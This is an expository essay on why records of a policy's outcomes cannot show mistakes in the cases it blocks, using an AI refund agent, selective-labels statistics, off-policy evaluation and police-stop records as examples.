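# Why logs cannot show the gaps in cases a policy has already blocked

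## How a policy removes cases from its own records

Organisations commonly judge their rules by studying records of their results. A lender looks at the loans it made, and a shop looks at the refunds it paid. But when a rule turns a case away, nobody learns how it would have ended, and many systems don't even record that it existed. A rule can therefore be wrong about the cases it turns away without the records showing the error.

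Suppose a shop that sells kitchen appliances uses an AI customer-service agent (a language model that can look up orders and issue payments) to handle refunds. The agent may not give refunds more than 30 days after a sale. The rule is meant to stop people from returning a kettle after a year of use, but its writer did not think about recalls. Four months after a customer buys a kettle, the manufacturer recalls that model because the handle comes off. If the customer asks for a refund, the agent gives the same refusal it would give someone who had grown tired of the colour.

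The 30-day rule is part of the shop's *policy*: the written or coded rules that decide which cases a system accepts, refuses or handles in a given way. The recalled kettle is a *gap*, meaning a case that the policy decides against its own purpose, decides ambiguously, or does not address. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, a study of language-model agents that work under company rules, give a formal version of this idea. They set the specified policy $\pi_{spec}$, which is the text the agent receives, against the required policy $\pi_{req}$, which is what the organisation actually wants. Each of the two assigns "permit" or "deny" to every pair of a situation $\sigma$ and an action $a$, and the gap is the set of pairs on which they disagree:

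$$\mathrm{Gap} = \{(\sigma, a) : \pi_{spec}(\sigma, a) \neq \pi_{req}(\sigma, a)\}$$

For the shop, $\sigma$ is a recalled kettle on day 120 and $a$ is paying the refund. The required policy permits the refund, but the shop has written down only the specified policy, which denies it.

A *log* is the stored record of cases and what happened in them. *Data-driven review* means judging a policy from patterns in its logs, such as how many refunds the shop paid and for which products. *Textual review* means judging a policy by reading its rules, or checking them mechanically, without using logs. A textual reviewer could find the recall problem by asking what the 30-day limit is for. Whether a data-driven reviewer can find it in the log depends on how the late requests disappeared.

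### Four ways for a late request to vanish

Suppose 400 customers in one year want a refund after day 30, and 40 of them own the recalled kettle. All 400 are *blocked cases*, meaning cases that the policy refuses, filters out or deters, so they are never completed.

Fifty of the 400 write to the agent. It refuses every one, and the system stores the conversation, the order number and a code for "over 30 days". The log has no outcome for these requests. If the agent had paid, the shop would have learned whether the customer returned the kettle, whether the fault was real and whether the customer ever bought anything there again. None of that happened, so more careful record-keeping would not have captured it. A *censored case* is one that is on record but whose outcome is missing because the policy blocked it. The reviewer can still see how late the fifty requests were, which products they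 concerned, what the customers wrote and whether the agent applied the rule evenly. If twelve customers mention the recall, she can read their messages. But she cannot tell from the log what paying the fifty would have cost or prevented.

Another hundred customers start with the form on the shop's website, which asks for the purchase date and rejects anything older than 30 days. The agent never sees them, and unless the developers chose to store failed attempts, the log has no record of them. They are *truncated cases*, cases that are not on record at all, so that even their number is unknown. The reviewer can tell that a cut-off is operating because none of the logged requests is older than 30 days, but she can't tell whether it blocked ten people or ten thousand. If the form saved the date and product number of each rejected request, the truncated cases would become censored ones, and she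 could count them and sort them by product. If it only counted rejections, she would know the total but not how many involved kettles.

Automatic checks of this sort are common around AI agents. Choi and colleagues review several systems that intercept an agent's actions before they take effect, and observe that all of them rely on the policy being complete and correct. If the policy has a gap, the software enforces the flawed rule as written.

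The remaining 250 customers read the refund terms and never ask for a refund. These cases are truncated too, but no change to the logging can recover them, because there was no attempt to log. At most, the shop knows how many people opened the terms page, and that count includes people who were only curious.

The missing cases cannot be reliably estimated from the ones on record. Twelve of the fifty refused requests, or 24 per cent, mention the recall, and 24 per cent of 400 is 96, but the true figure is 40. The estimate is too high because owners of the dangerous kettle were more persistent than other late customers, so they are over-represented among those who wrote to the agent. If they had gone straight to the manufacturer instead, the estimate would have been too low. The reviewer does not know the figure of 400 either. Lenders have the same problem on a large scale. *Bridging Prediction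 and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair the algorithms were for everyone who applied.

Finally, a review can leave out cases that are still in the log. An analyst who prepares the shop's annual refund report may reasonably filter out the refusals because no refund took place. The fifty requests are then censored for her but truncated for the managers who read her report. This loss is the easiest to undo, since she can rerun the count without the filter if someone remembers it is there.

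Exclusions like hers are ordinary and often well founded. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. It left out deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions are sensible for a study of what people use the chatbot for, but someone who wanted to know whether OpenAI bans the wrong people would find none of those people in the sample.

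An analyst can also fill in the missing outcomes with a guess, which is worse than dropping the blocked cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data that count patients who never had a laboratory test as healthy. If $y = 1$ means the patient has the disease and $t = 1$ means a doctor ordered the test, the recorded label is $\tilde{y} = y \cdot t$, which is zero for every untested patient, sick or well. The shop does the same thing if its dashboard records a refused request as "resolved".

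### Which gaps leave a trace

The recalled kettle is a missing exception inside a prohibition. Choi and colleagues call this class "under-specified exceptions", and they found a similar case in τ-bench, a set of test tasks in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The retail policy allows a customer to exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. A customer whose chair arrived broken wants the identical chair again. The written policy doesn't let the agent agree, although the intended policy permits the swap for defective goods. An agent that refuses is, in their phrase, "compliant but wrong", and its refusal looks exactly like a correct one. The researchers could tell the difference because the benchmark, unlike a shop's log, came with an answer key, and in some tasks the key contradicted the written policy.

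Silence or ambiguity about cases that the policy permits does show up in the log. Suppose the shop's rule is unclear about whether the 30 days run from the order or from the delivery. Some customers in the disputed days will get refunds and others will not, and a reviewer who sorts the log by date will see that the agent treated similar cases differently.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, measured this effect on a later version of the same benchmark. Its airline policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets but has no clause on whether a customer may cancel and rebook, which achieves the same result through permitted steps. On one task that depended on this question, three language models had four attempts each; one succeeded four times, another three times and the third twice. Across the seven airline tasks affected by such defects, results varied between repeated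 attempts 1.62 times as much as on the other tasks. Seven tasks and three models make a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect when neither the policy text nor anything else settles a choice.

One way an ambiguity can stay hidden, even when the case comes up, is that the models agree on the stricter reading. The airline policy offers compensation for a delay "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking. The models mostly treated the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld the compensation, so they matched the answer key once in 24 attempts on two tasks with this clause. In an ordinary log, those refusals would look like a settled rule, even though Choi and colleagues, who examined the clause independently, concluded that compensation should not depend on a change.

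Software can also settle a question before the agent reaches it. Cao found two ambiguities in the retail policy, one of them about whether a customer may still cancel or return an order after modifying it. The retail tools reject any further change to a modified order. Neither ambiguity affected a result in 1,368 runs. The policy text still had gaps, but the tools had settled one of them by enforcing a prohibition the policy didn't state.

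### What data-driven review does well

For the cases a policy permits, logs can show things that the policy's text can't, most obviously how often each case occurs. The text of the refund policy doesn't show whether the shop pays ten refunds a week or ten thousand, or which toaster accounts for half of them, and without those numbers nobody can work out what a rule costs. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated public page, gives similar figures for ChatGPT. It uses a sample of messages that runs to September 2026 to show which topics come up most often, at work and outside it, and how they differ between age groups.

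Logs also show drift, a slow change in what people bring to a system. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent of consumer ChatGPT use between June 2024 and June 2025, while total daily messages grew from 451 million to about 2.6 billion. They traced most of the shift to changing habits within each cohort of users rather than to the arrival of new kinds of user. A rule that suited the traffic of 2024 may fit that of 2025 badly, and the mismatch would first become visible in the log.

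People also use models in ways that nobody foresaw. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations with its Claude models. A language model summarises each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries, a model titles each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. In a trial on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, the system put 94 per cent in the right category. Anthropic's staff used it to find a network of accounts that mass-produced keywords for search-engine optimisation. No single conversation in the network broke the rules, so checking conversations one at a time would not have flagged any of them.

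Tamkin and colleagues also used the system to look for mistakes in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. They had a separate model rate how concerning conversations were, then looked for groups with many flags and low ratings. These groups included requests for résumé help and conversations about the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. In a sense, they used a log to find an over-strict rule, but the method needed flagged conversations that were still on record and a standard of judgement from outside the classifier, which the second model supplied. A log of blocked cases often lacks both. The shop could run the same check on its fifty stored refusals, but not on the other 350 customers.

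Rare cases are hard to find even when they are recorded. Tamkin and colleagues say that their system cannot prove the absence of a pattern and is not useful for finding a single extreme case. In its ordinary, privacy-protecting mode, the system also discards groups with too few accounts, and a dozen kettle owners could easily fall below that threshold.

### The claim, stated precisely

A fixed rule is one that the system applies to every case alike. Its log lacks the outcomes that would have followed from the opposite decisions, so it cannot show that the rule blocks the wrong cases. Once the agent pays some late requests, even by mistake, the shop has outcomes for requests of that sort and can begin to compare. A stored refusal may still contain a strong hint, such as a customer's remark about a loose handle, but a reader needs to know what the rule is for before she can recognise the refusal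 as an error.

A clean log is not evidence against the rule either. The 30-day limit may be right for the 360 late customers whose kettles were never recalled, but the shop's records would look the same if it were wrong for all 400 late customers.

Data with this defect are called *selective labels*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) includes lending and bail among its examples. A lender observes repayment only if it makes the loan, and a court must release a defendant to learn whether he would return. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises because only patients whom a doctor selects for a definitive test get a definitive diagnosis. In content moderation, a filter that blocks a post before publication also prevents the reactions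 that might have shown the post to be harmless.

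## What can be proved from logs alone

For each refund request, let $X$ be everything the shop records before it decides: the item, the date of sale and the customer's message. Let $D$ be the decision, with $D = 1$ for paying and $D = 0$ for refusing. Let $Y = 1$ if the customer should get the money, given the purpose of the refund policy, and $Y = 0$ if not. The shop learns $Y$ only when the agent pays, because it then gets the item back and inspects it. The log therefore holds $X$, $D$ and the product $DY$, which equals $Y$ for a paid request and 0 for a refused one, regardless of $Y$.

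With enough rows, a reviewer can work out how common each kind of request is, how often the agent pays it, and how often payment was right when the agent paid, $P(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 1)$. To judge the refusals, she needs $P(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 0)$, which no row of the log gives. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that users want to know how likely an outcome is, but a model trained on such records estimates how likely it is among people for whom a human decision-maker already expected it.

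### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose that none of the late customers ought to get a refund in world A, and that all of them ought to in world B. Every refusal is then right in A and wrong in B. The two worlds have the same customers, products, dates and messages, and the same on-time requests with the same outcomes. The agent follows the same rule in both, so it makes the same decisions. Every late request has $D = 0$, so its entry for $DY$ is zero in both worlds, and the two logs are identical.

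Suppose two possible worlds produce the same log, but the refusals are correct in world A and mistaken in world B. A review method that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both worlds, so whichever verdict it returns is wrong in one of them. If the method uses randomness, its probability of returning each verdict is still the same in both worlds, so its probabilities of being right in A and in B add up to at most one. This holds regardless of the log's size or the method's sophistication.

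Messages that mention a recall make world A hard to believe only for a reviewer who already knows, from a source other than the log, what a recall is.

In the mixed worlds between A and B, some refusals were right. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) state the general point for yes-or-no outcomes in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. If an analyst assumes nothing about how the cases were selected, they can give the missing outcomes any probabilities from 0 to 1, separately for each kind of case, and still reproduce the observed data exactly.

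The missing outcomes can also reverse the ranking of two predictors. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are recorded for a quarter of a population, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so each is wrong on half the recorded cases. The paper scores them by their average error in the worst-predicted half of the whole population. If every hidden outcome is 0, the predictor that always predicts 0 scores 0.25 and the other scores 1. If every hidden outcome is 1, the scores swap. Every case in this example had some chance of being recorded, so the problem can arise even without a fixed rule.

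### How wrong could the rule be?

The log cannot settle whether the refusals were right, but it can limit how much damage they could have done. Take a larger retailer with the same 30-day rule and 10,000 refund requests on record. The agent paid the 9,000 that came in time, and later inspection showed that it had decided 180 of them wrongly. It refused the 1,000 late ones. The error rate over all requests is

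$$P(\text{error}) = P(D = 1, Y = 0) + P(D = 0, Y = 1).$$

The log gives the first term, which is 180 out of 10,000, or 1.8 per cent. The second term must be between zero and 10 per cent, the share of requests the agent refused. So the error rate is between 1.8 and 11.8 per cent.

Economists associate this kind of worst-case bound with Charles Manski, who argued for reporting every value the data allow before adding assumptions to pick one. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) start from the same limits in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. The probability of any unobserved combination of decision and outcome lies between zero and the share of such cases that the old policy refused.

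More data of the same kind does not narrow the range. A log a hundred times as long would reduce the sampling error in the 1.8 per cent from about ±0.25 percentage points to about ±0.025, but the extra refusals would also have no recorded outcomes, so the range would still be ten points wide. A better calculation cannot narrow it either, because every count of wrongful refusals from 0 to 1,000 fits the log. The width of the range equals the refusal rate, so a stricter rule is harder to check. If the retailer cut its limit to 14 days and refused 4,000 requests as a result, the range would be 40 points wide.

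Comparing two rules can leave less uncertainty than judging either alone. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 late requests came between day 31 and day 45, and the retailer is considering a 45-day limit. Each rule, bounded separately, has an error rate of 1.8 to 11.8 per cent, so the two rates could differ by up to 10 points in either direction. But both rules refuse the 700 requests that came after day 45, so they make the same errors there, and those errors cancel out. The rules differ only on the other 300, so the rates can differ by at most 3 points in either direction. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this cancellation gives narrower intervals for several measures of performance, including accuracy. The log still can't show whether the longer limit would remove errors or add them, because it has no outcomes for any of the 300.

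All these bounds need a count of the refusals. If a web form turns late customers away without storing anything, the log has 9,000 rows and 180 errors, and the reviewer calculates an error rate of 2 per cent. With $N$ missing requests, the true rate lies between

$$\frac{180}{9{,}000 + N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{180 + N}{9{,}000 + N}.$$

For $N = 1{,}000$ this is the same 1.8 to 11.8 per cent as before, and for $N = 9{,}000$ it is 1 to 51 per cent. The reviewer doesn't know $N$, so she has no useful bound. The form would only need to count rejections to give her one.

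### Estimating a new policy from an old policy's log

A company that suspects its policy is wrong will usually want to know how a different one would perform before trying it. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a new policy's results from an old policy's log, usually by reweighting the logged cases.

Suppose 1,000 customers bring back a faulty toaster in time, and the old policy picks at random, offering one in five a refund and the rest a repair. The retailer wants to know how many would shop there again if everyone got a refund. Of the 200 who got one, 150 came back. Each of the 200 stands for five customers, so the estimate is 750 out of 1,000. The weight of five is the inverse of the *propensity*, the probability with which the old policy chose a refund, and the method is therefore called inverse-propensity weighting. In Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with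 Deficient Support*, the estimator is, with $a$ for the action,

$$\hat{R}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)} \, r_i .$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $\pi$ is the new one, $a_i$ is the action the old policy took in case $x_i$, and $r_i$ is the reward, which can be any measure of how well things turned out.

The estimate is right on average if the old policy has *full support* for the new one, meaning that the old policy had some chance of making any decision the new policy might make in a given case. The *support* of a policy is the set of case-and-decision pairs that it sometimes produces and that can therefore appear in its log. Paying on day 120 is outside the support of the 30-day rule.

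One might expect the formula to fail visibly here, with a division by zero. It doesn't, because the log has no row with a late payment in it. The calculation runs as usual and leaves those payments out. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a \in \mathcal{U}(x)} \pi(a \mid x)\, \delta(x, a)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is the set of actions that the old policy never takes in case $x$, and $\delta(x, a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ in that case. In size, the bias equals the reward that the new policy could expect from its unsupported actions.

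Suppose the retailer considers paying for recalled products of any age. A hundred of the 1,000 late requests concern such products, and each payment would be worth £30 to the retailer in injuries prevented and customers kept. The exception would be worth £3,000, or 30p for each of the 10,000 requests. The estimate omits this entire value, so it is 30p too low.

Leaving an action out has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, so the resulting error depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the retailer records gains, untried exceptions look worthless, but if it records only costs, as negative numbers, they look free, and a policy of paying everyone scores far too well. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in an experiment from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, the plain estimator did much worse, even though the shift didn't change which actions were better.

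Unlimited data does not fix this. In another of their examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60 per cent of the time and each earns −1, contributing −0.6 to its average. The estimator omits those actions, so the bad policy also appears to average −0.1, and a learning algorithm may choose it.

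A reviewer can at least use the log to measure how far a proposed policy goes beyond its support. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected weight in the formula and the unsupported share of the new policy's decisions add up to one. If the retailer proposes to pay everybody, the average weight over its 10,000 rows is 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the share of late requests. This check works only if the refused cases are in the log. If the web form has discarded them, the average over the remaining 9,000 rows is exactly 1, so the check finds no unsupported decisions in a policy that the reviewer can't evaluate.

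The same arithmetic applies to data filtered before use. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at TikTok trained a model to moderate videos and live streams. Quality filters keep a clip of type $x$ with probability $S(x)$, so that type's share of the training data is proportional to its share of the traffic multiplied by $S(x)$. The filters tend to drop noisy recordings and hard-to-align clips, some of which the model needs in order to learn the line between allowed and forbidden content. If the filters keep one such clip in ten, giving it a weight of ten makes up for the missing nine, but if they keep none, the weighted total is zero whatever the weight. According to the paper, reweighting "cannot recover a case type with zero retained support", and the team has to change what it collects or what it filters.

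In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) say that when many of the new policy's actions lack support, old data alone cannot remove the bias unless the analyst has learned the reward of every action. Their remedy is to try some of the missing actions.

A company can also avoid the problem by staying close to what it already does. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend capping how often a new policy may take unsupported actions, an approach that did well in their tests. The cap is sensible for a company that wants to avoid adopting a policy it can't assess, but it doesn't help find the recall gap because it discourages paying on day 120. Wei reports earlier work showing that a fixed cut-off can make the policies a company later learns from its data worse than they need to be.

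### Repairs that add assumptions

An analyst can get a single answer about the refused cases only by assuming something about them. The log can't confirm that assumption, but the analyst can consider what it would mean for the 30-day rule.

Liu and colleagues show that the missing outcomes stop being an obstacle if two conditions hold. The first is that outcomes are *missing at random*, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is on record doesn't depend on what the outcome is. The second is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case has some chance of being on record and some chance of not being. Human decisions often violate the first condition, because a loan officer may act on an impression from an interview that she never wrote down. The 30-day rule satisfies it, since only the date affects the decision. But the rule lacks overlap, because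 a late request has no chance of payment. Fuller notes on why the agent refused would help if she had been using her discretion, but under this rule the reason would always be the same.

Mansouri relaxes the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. The odds of the outcome in hidden cases may differ from the odds in observed cases of the same kind by up to a factor $\Gamma$, which the analyst chooses. If half the observed cases have the outcome and $\Gamma = 2$, the rate among the hidden ones lies between one third and two thirds. The result is a range of possible risks that even unlimited data would not narrow to a single value. Mansouri also works out which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering. In an experiment that deliberately masked known loan repayment outcomes, recovering about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61 per cent of the estimated ambiguity,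 compared with 16 per cent when they were chosen at random.

Neither the factor $\Gamma$ nor the audit transfers easily to the late refunds. $\Gamma$ multiplies an observed rate for the same kind of case, and there is no such rate for recalled kettles on day 120. The audit recovers outcomes that exist somewhere. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist for everyone but are hidden from those that come about only if the decision-maker accepts. The state of the kettle's handle is hidden, and the shop could ask for a photograph. The customer's loyalty after a refund comes about only if the shop grants one, so the shop cannot look it up after refusing.

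Another fix is to learn from the allowed cases most like the refused ones. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) developed a method that does this for fixed rules at the cut-off. A request on day 31 is much like one on day 30, so what the shop learned by paying on day 30 should hold on day 31 if results change smoothly with time. They applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got a coupon. It predicted that offering the coupon to more people would bring in more revenue than the coupons cost.

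Smoothness identifies results only at the boundary. To draw conclusions about cases further away, Narita and colleagues have to assume that the average difference in reward between two actions is the same for every kind of case. For the shop, this means assuming that the advantage of paying over refusing is no greater for a recalled kettle on day 120 than for an unwanted one on day 30, which rules out the gap by assumption. The comparison needs care even at the boundary, because customers who know about the deadline hurry to meet it, so those who write on day 30 may differ from those who write on day 31. A log might support moving the limit by a few days, but not an exception for recalls.

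Extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones can be worse than guessing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* tested three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), trained on patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients. Among patients who had no test, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days. Those events are an imperfect proxy for missed disease, so the two sets of scores don't measure quite the same thing. But the paper also reproduces the failure in a simulation where the risk estimates for tested patients are perfect, so poor training is not the cause. The failure probably occurs because doctors order catheterisation for someone with a normal ECG only when something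 else worries them. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model that learns this association will misjudge untested ones.

Economists have an older repair in James Heckman's selection model of 1979, which adds an equation for the selection itself. For a lender, one equation predicts the outcome of a loan from the applicant's features, and another predicts whether the lender approves it. Each has an error term for whatever the records leave out. If the two error terms are correlated, the approved applicants are an unusual sample, and the model corrects for this:

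$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z, D = 1] = X\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(Z\gamma).$$

The score $Z\gamma$ measures how likely approval was, $\rho$ is the correlation between the error terms, $\sigma$ is the spread of the error in the outcome, and $\lambda$ is a known function that grows as approval becomes less likely. The correction relies on the error terms being jointly normal. In practice, it also requires a variable that affects approval but not repayment, such as how busy the loan officer was that day. The 30-day rule has no error term, because the date alone determines approval. The correction therefore drops out, leaving $X\beta$, a line the analyst fitted to requests from the first 30 days and extended to day 120.

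Lenders often use *reject inference*, a family of methods that estimate outcomes for refused applicants. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on the loans it made, predicts which refused applicants would have repaid, and retrains the model with these predictions added to the data. The dataset now looks complete, but the added rows contain nothing about repayment that the lender had not already learned from approved applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers a similar step for checking fairness. It calls it naive to measure disparities only among accepted people, and has the decision-maker predict the unseen outcomes instead.

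How much can be learned from the logs depends on the old policy. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the deployed model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case has a positive outcome. A reject-inference model trained on those records would have no negative outcomes to learn from.

Sachdeva and colleagues show that when predictions fill the gaps, the bias equals the predictions' average error on unsupported actions, which is unknown. When they gave the prediction model fewer input features, the estimators that relied on it became substantially less accurate. Doubly robust estimators normally tolerate a mistake in either the propensities or the predictions, but they lose this protection for unsupported actions, where they have only the predictions to rely on.

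### When a rule agrees with itself

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that if experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the experts are probably right about it. Their procedure estimates $P(D = 1 \mid X)$, the probability that an expert accepts a case with features $X$. Where this probability is below a small threshold, the procedure fills in the missing outcome with the experts' decision, $Y = 0$. Where experts accept more often, it leaves the data unchanged and can use ordinary reweighting.

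De-Arteaga and colleagues tested filling in outcomes for cases that experts consistently reject, using data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate. The data included only the first report about each of 47,305 children, and the outcome was whether the child went into care within two years. With a threshold of 5 per cent, filling in outcomes made no difference to overall performance, probably because the workers rejected few calls that consistently. In a partly artificial version of the data, where the confident rejections were correct by construction, a model trained without the filled-in outcomes did poorly, but this was visible only when the test data included the filled-in cases. The experiment shows that the method works when the experts are right, but it can't show whether they are right. The researchers leave to future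 work the case in which experts agree because they share a misconception.

A fixed rule is an extreme version of that case. It refuses every late request, so the estimated probability of payment after day 30 is zero, which is below any threshold. The procedure would fill in $Y = 0$ for all 1,000 late requests, including those for recalled kettles, and so treat every refusal as correct. The retailer's error rate would come out at 1.8 per cent, the lowest value the log allows. This is an inference from how the procedure works, since De-Arteaga and colleagues tested it on human decisions. Agreement among people is evidence to the extent that they judged separately, but the rule's 1,000 refusals all come from one judgement, which its writer made before any of the requests arrived.

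The distinction also matters for human decisions. In one of the paper's examples, every judge would detain defendants who are not eligible for bail. The judges may agree because the law requires it rather than because of their expertise. Bail studies often compare strict judges with lenient ones, but this isn't possible when a rule leaves judges no discretion.

Liu and colleagues fill in the missing outcomes in the same way, but for a different purpose. They assume that the existing rule was right about every case with a missing outcome, so its measured error there is zero, and then check whether another rule would still do better. If one would, it improves on the existing rule whatever the missing outcomes are. This test can show that a rule can be improved on, but passing it doesn't show that the rule is good, because the calculation counts all the rule's refusals as correct from the start.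 Their theorem also excludes kinds of case that have no outcomes on record, so the retailer could not use it on its late requests.

Asking people about individual cases adds new information. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and treats those guesses as imperfect but clinically meaningful. An employee who read the refused requests and knew about the recall could likewise disagree with the 30-day rule, while the rule's own decisions always follow it.

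## What filtered records hide: police stops, access requests and AI refusals

### Police stops

New York police officers have to report when they stop and question a pedestrian, along with any force they used. They report nothing when they notice someone and let them pass, so the city's stop records cover only the people they detained. The people they let pass are truncated cases, and nobody knows how many there are.

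Researchers have often used such records to ask whether the police treat minority civilians more harshly than white ones. They usually compare how often officers used force in stops of each group, after adjusting for recorded details such as place and time. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this comparison fails if race also affects whom officers stop.

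Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians in the same circumstances. In each group, 100 people are committing an assault and 200 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone committing an assault, but the only jaywalkers they stop are minority civilians. They use force against 40 of the white assault suspects, 50 of the minority assault suspects and 20 of the minority jaywalkers.

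| | People seen | Stops on record | Uses of force | Force per stop | Force per person seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| Minority | 1,000 | 300 | 70 | 23% | 7% |

The officers are harsher towards minority civilians at both steps. But an analyst with only the stop records finds force in 40 per cent of stops of white civilians and 23 per cent of stops of minority civilians, and might conclude that the police are biased against white people. The 200 jaywalking stops cause this reversal because they rarely involve force and so lower the minority average, while the white jaywalkers who would have lowered the white average are not on record.

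If the form recorded the offence, the analyst could compare only the assaults and would find the difference between 50 and 40 per cent. Real forms contain some such details. But officers also act on suspicion or a sense of threat, which can lead to both a stop and the use of force, and Knox and colleagues doubt that officers' own reports capture those impressions reliably. Even a fair comparison of assaults would miss the 20 jaywalkers who met with force only because an officer stopped them when he would not have stopped a white person.

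Knox and colleagues call a stop of a minority civilian a *racial stop* if the officer would have let a white person go in the same circumstances. They write $\rho$ for the share of racial stops among all recorded stops of minority civilians. The effect of race on force in those recorded stops is then

$$\text{effect} = (\text{minority force rate} - \text{white force rate}) + \rho \times \text{white force rate}.$$

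The part in brackets is the usual estimate. It compares every minority stop with the white force rate, but the right comparison for a racial stop is zero, because the police can't use force in a stop that never happens. The last term corrects for this. In the example, $\rho$ is two thirds, so the effect is −16.7 + 26.7 = 10 percentage points, or 30 of the 300 minority stops. Those 30 are the 20 jaywalkers and the 10 additional assault suspects.

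The correction depends on four assumptions:

- Every use of force is on record.
- The police never stop a white person whom they would have let go if that person had belonged to a minority.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters that would lead to a stop whatever the person's race as it is in racial stops.
- Once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded details, the encounters with the two groups are objectively alike.

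The researchers concede that the last assumption is strong and that nobody can test it without data on people who were not stopped. They also note that the second assumption could fail if officers stop white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods because they suspect them of buying drugs. When the researchers left out all stops for suspected drug deals, their results were much the same.

The value of $\rho$ cannot be calculated from the records. According to Knox and colleagues, any value from zero up to but not including one could have produced the same records, so they turned to earlier studies. One compared stops with each group's previous arrests, and its results implied that about 32 per cent of stops of Black civilians in New York were racial stops. Another found that 3.8 per cent of stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime, against 2.5 per cent for Black people.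 If stops that would have happened regardless of race turn up evidence equally often in both groups, at least 34 per cent of the stops of Black people must be racial stops, and more if any racial stops turned up evidence. The two figures are close, but both studies used stop data from the same police department, though from different years.

With these values, Knox and colleagues reanalysed about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013 that the economist Roland Fryer had used in a 2019 study. The usual method gives an estimate of about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians handcuffed because of their race, while the corrected estimate is about 56,000. In these records, police used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. The usual method attributes about 10 per cent of those incidents to discrimination, and the corrected method attributes 39 per cent.

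For the average over all stops, including those of white people, the correction gives a range, because the records do not show how force against minority civilians divides between racial stops and other stops. The usual estimate is that being Black rather than white adds 23 uses of force per 1,000 stops, while the corrected range is 87 to 97. For Hispanic civilians, the usual estimate is 15 and the corrected range is 79 to 88. Both ranges use $\rho = 0.35$. The article gave 0.32 for Black civilians, but *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) traces the difference to a coding error and reports that the intended value slightly changes the numbers but not the conclusions. The earlier *Erratum* (2020) concerns how often officers pushed Hispanic people against a wall because of their ethnicity. The usual method gives a statistically insignificant 2.4 cases per 1,000 stops, and the corrected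 figure is at least 22, where the article's text had said 26.

All these corrections grow with $\rho$. If there were no racial stops, which the stop records alone cannot rule out, the range would shrink to the usual estimate. The evidence that Fryer's method understates discrimination is therefore only as strong as the outside evidence that the police discriminate when they choose whom to stop. Knox and colleagues regard that outside evidence as overwhelming, and cite studies in which racial differences in stops remained after researchers adjusted for differences in crime.

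Knox and colleagues also found that Fryer's analysis added a second filter. To study serious force, Fryer dropped every stop in which officers had used a lesser kind. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 21.5 per cent of all stops and 99.8 per cent of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues could undo this step because the dropped stops were still in the original data, just as the analyst who left refusals out of the shop's refund report could put them back.

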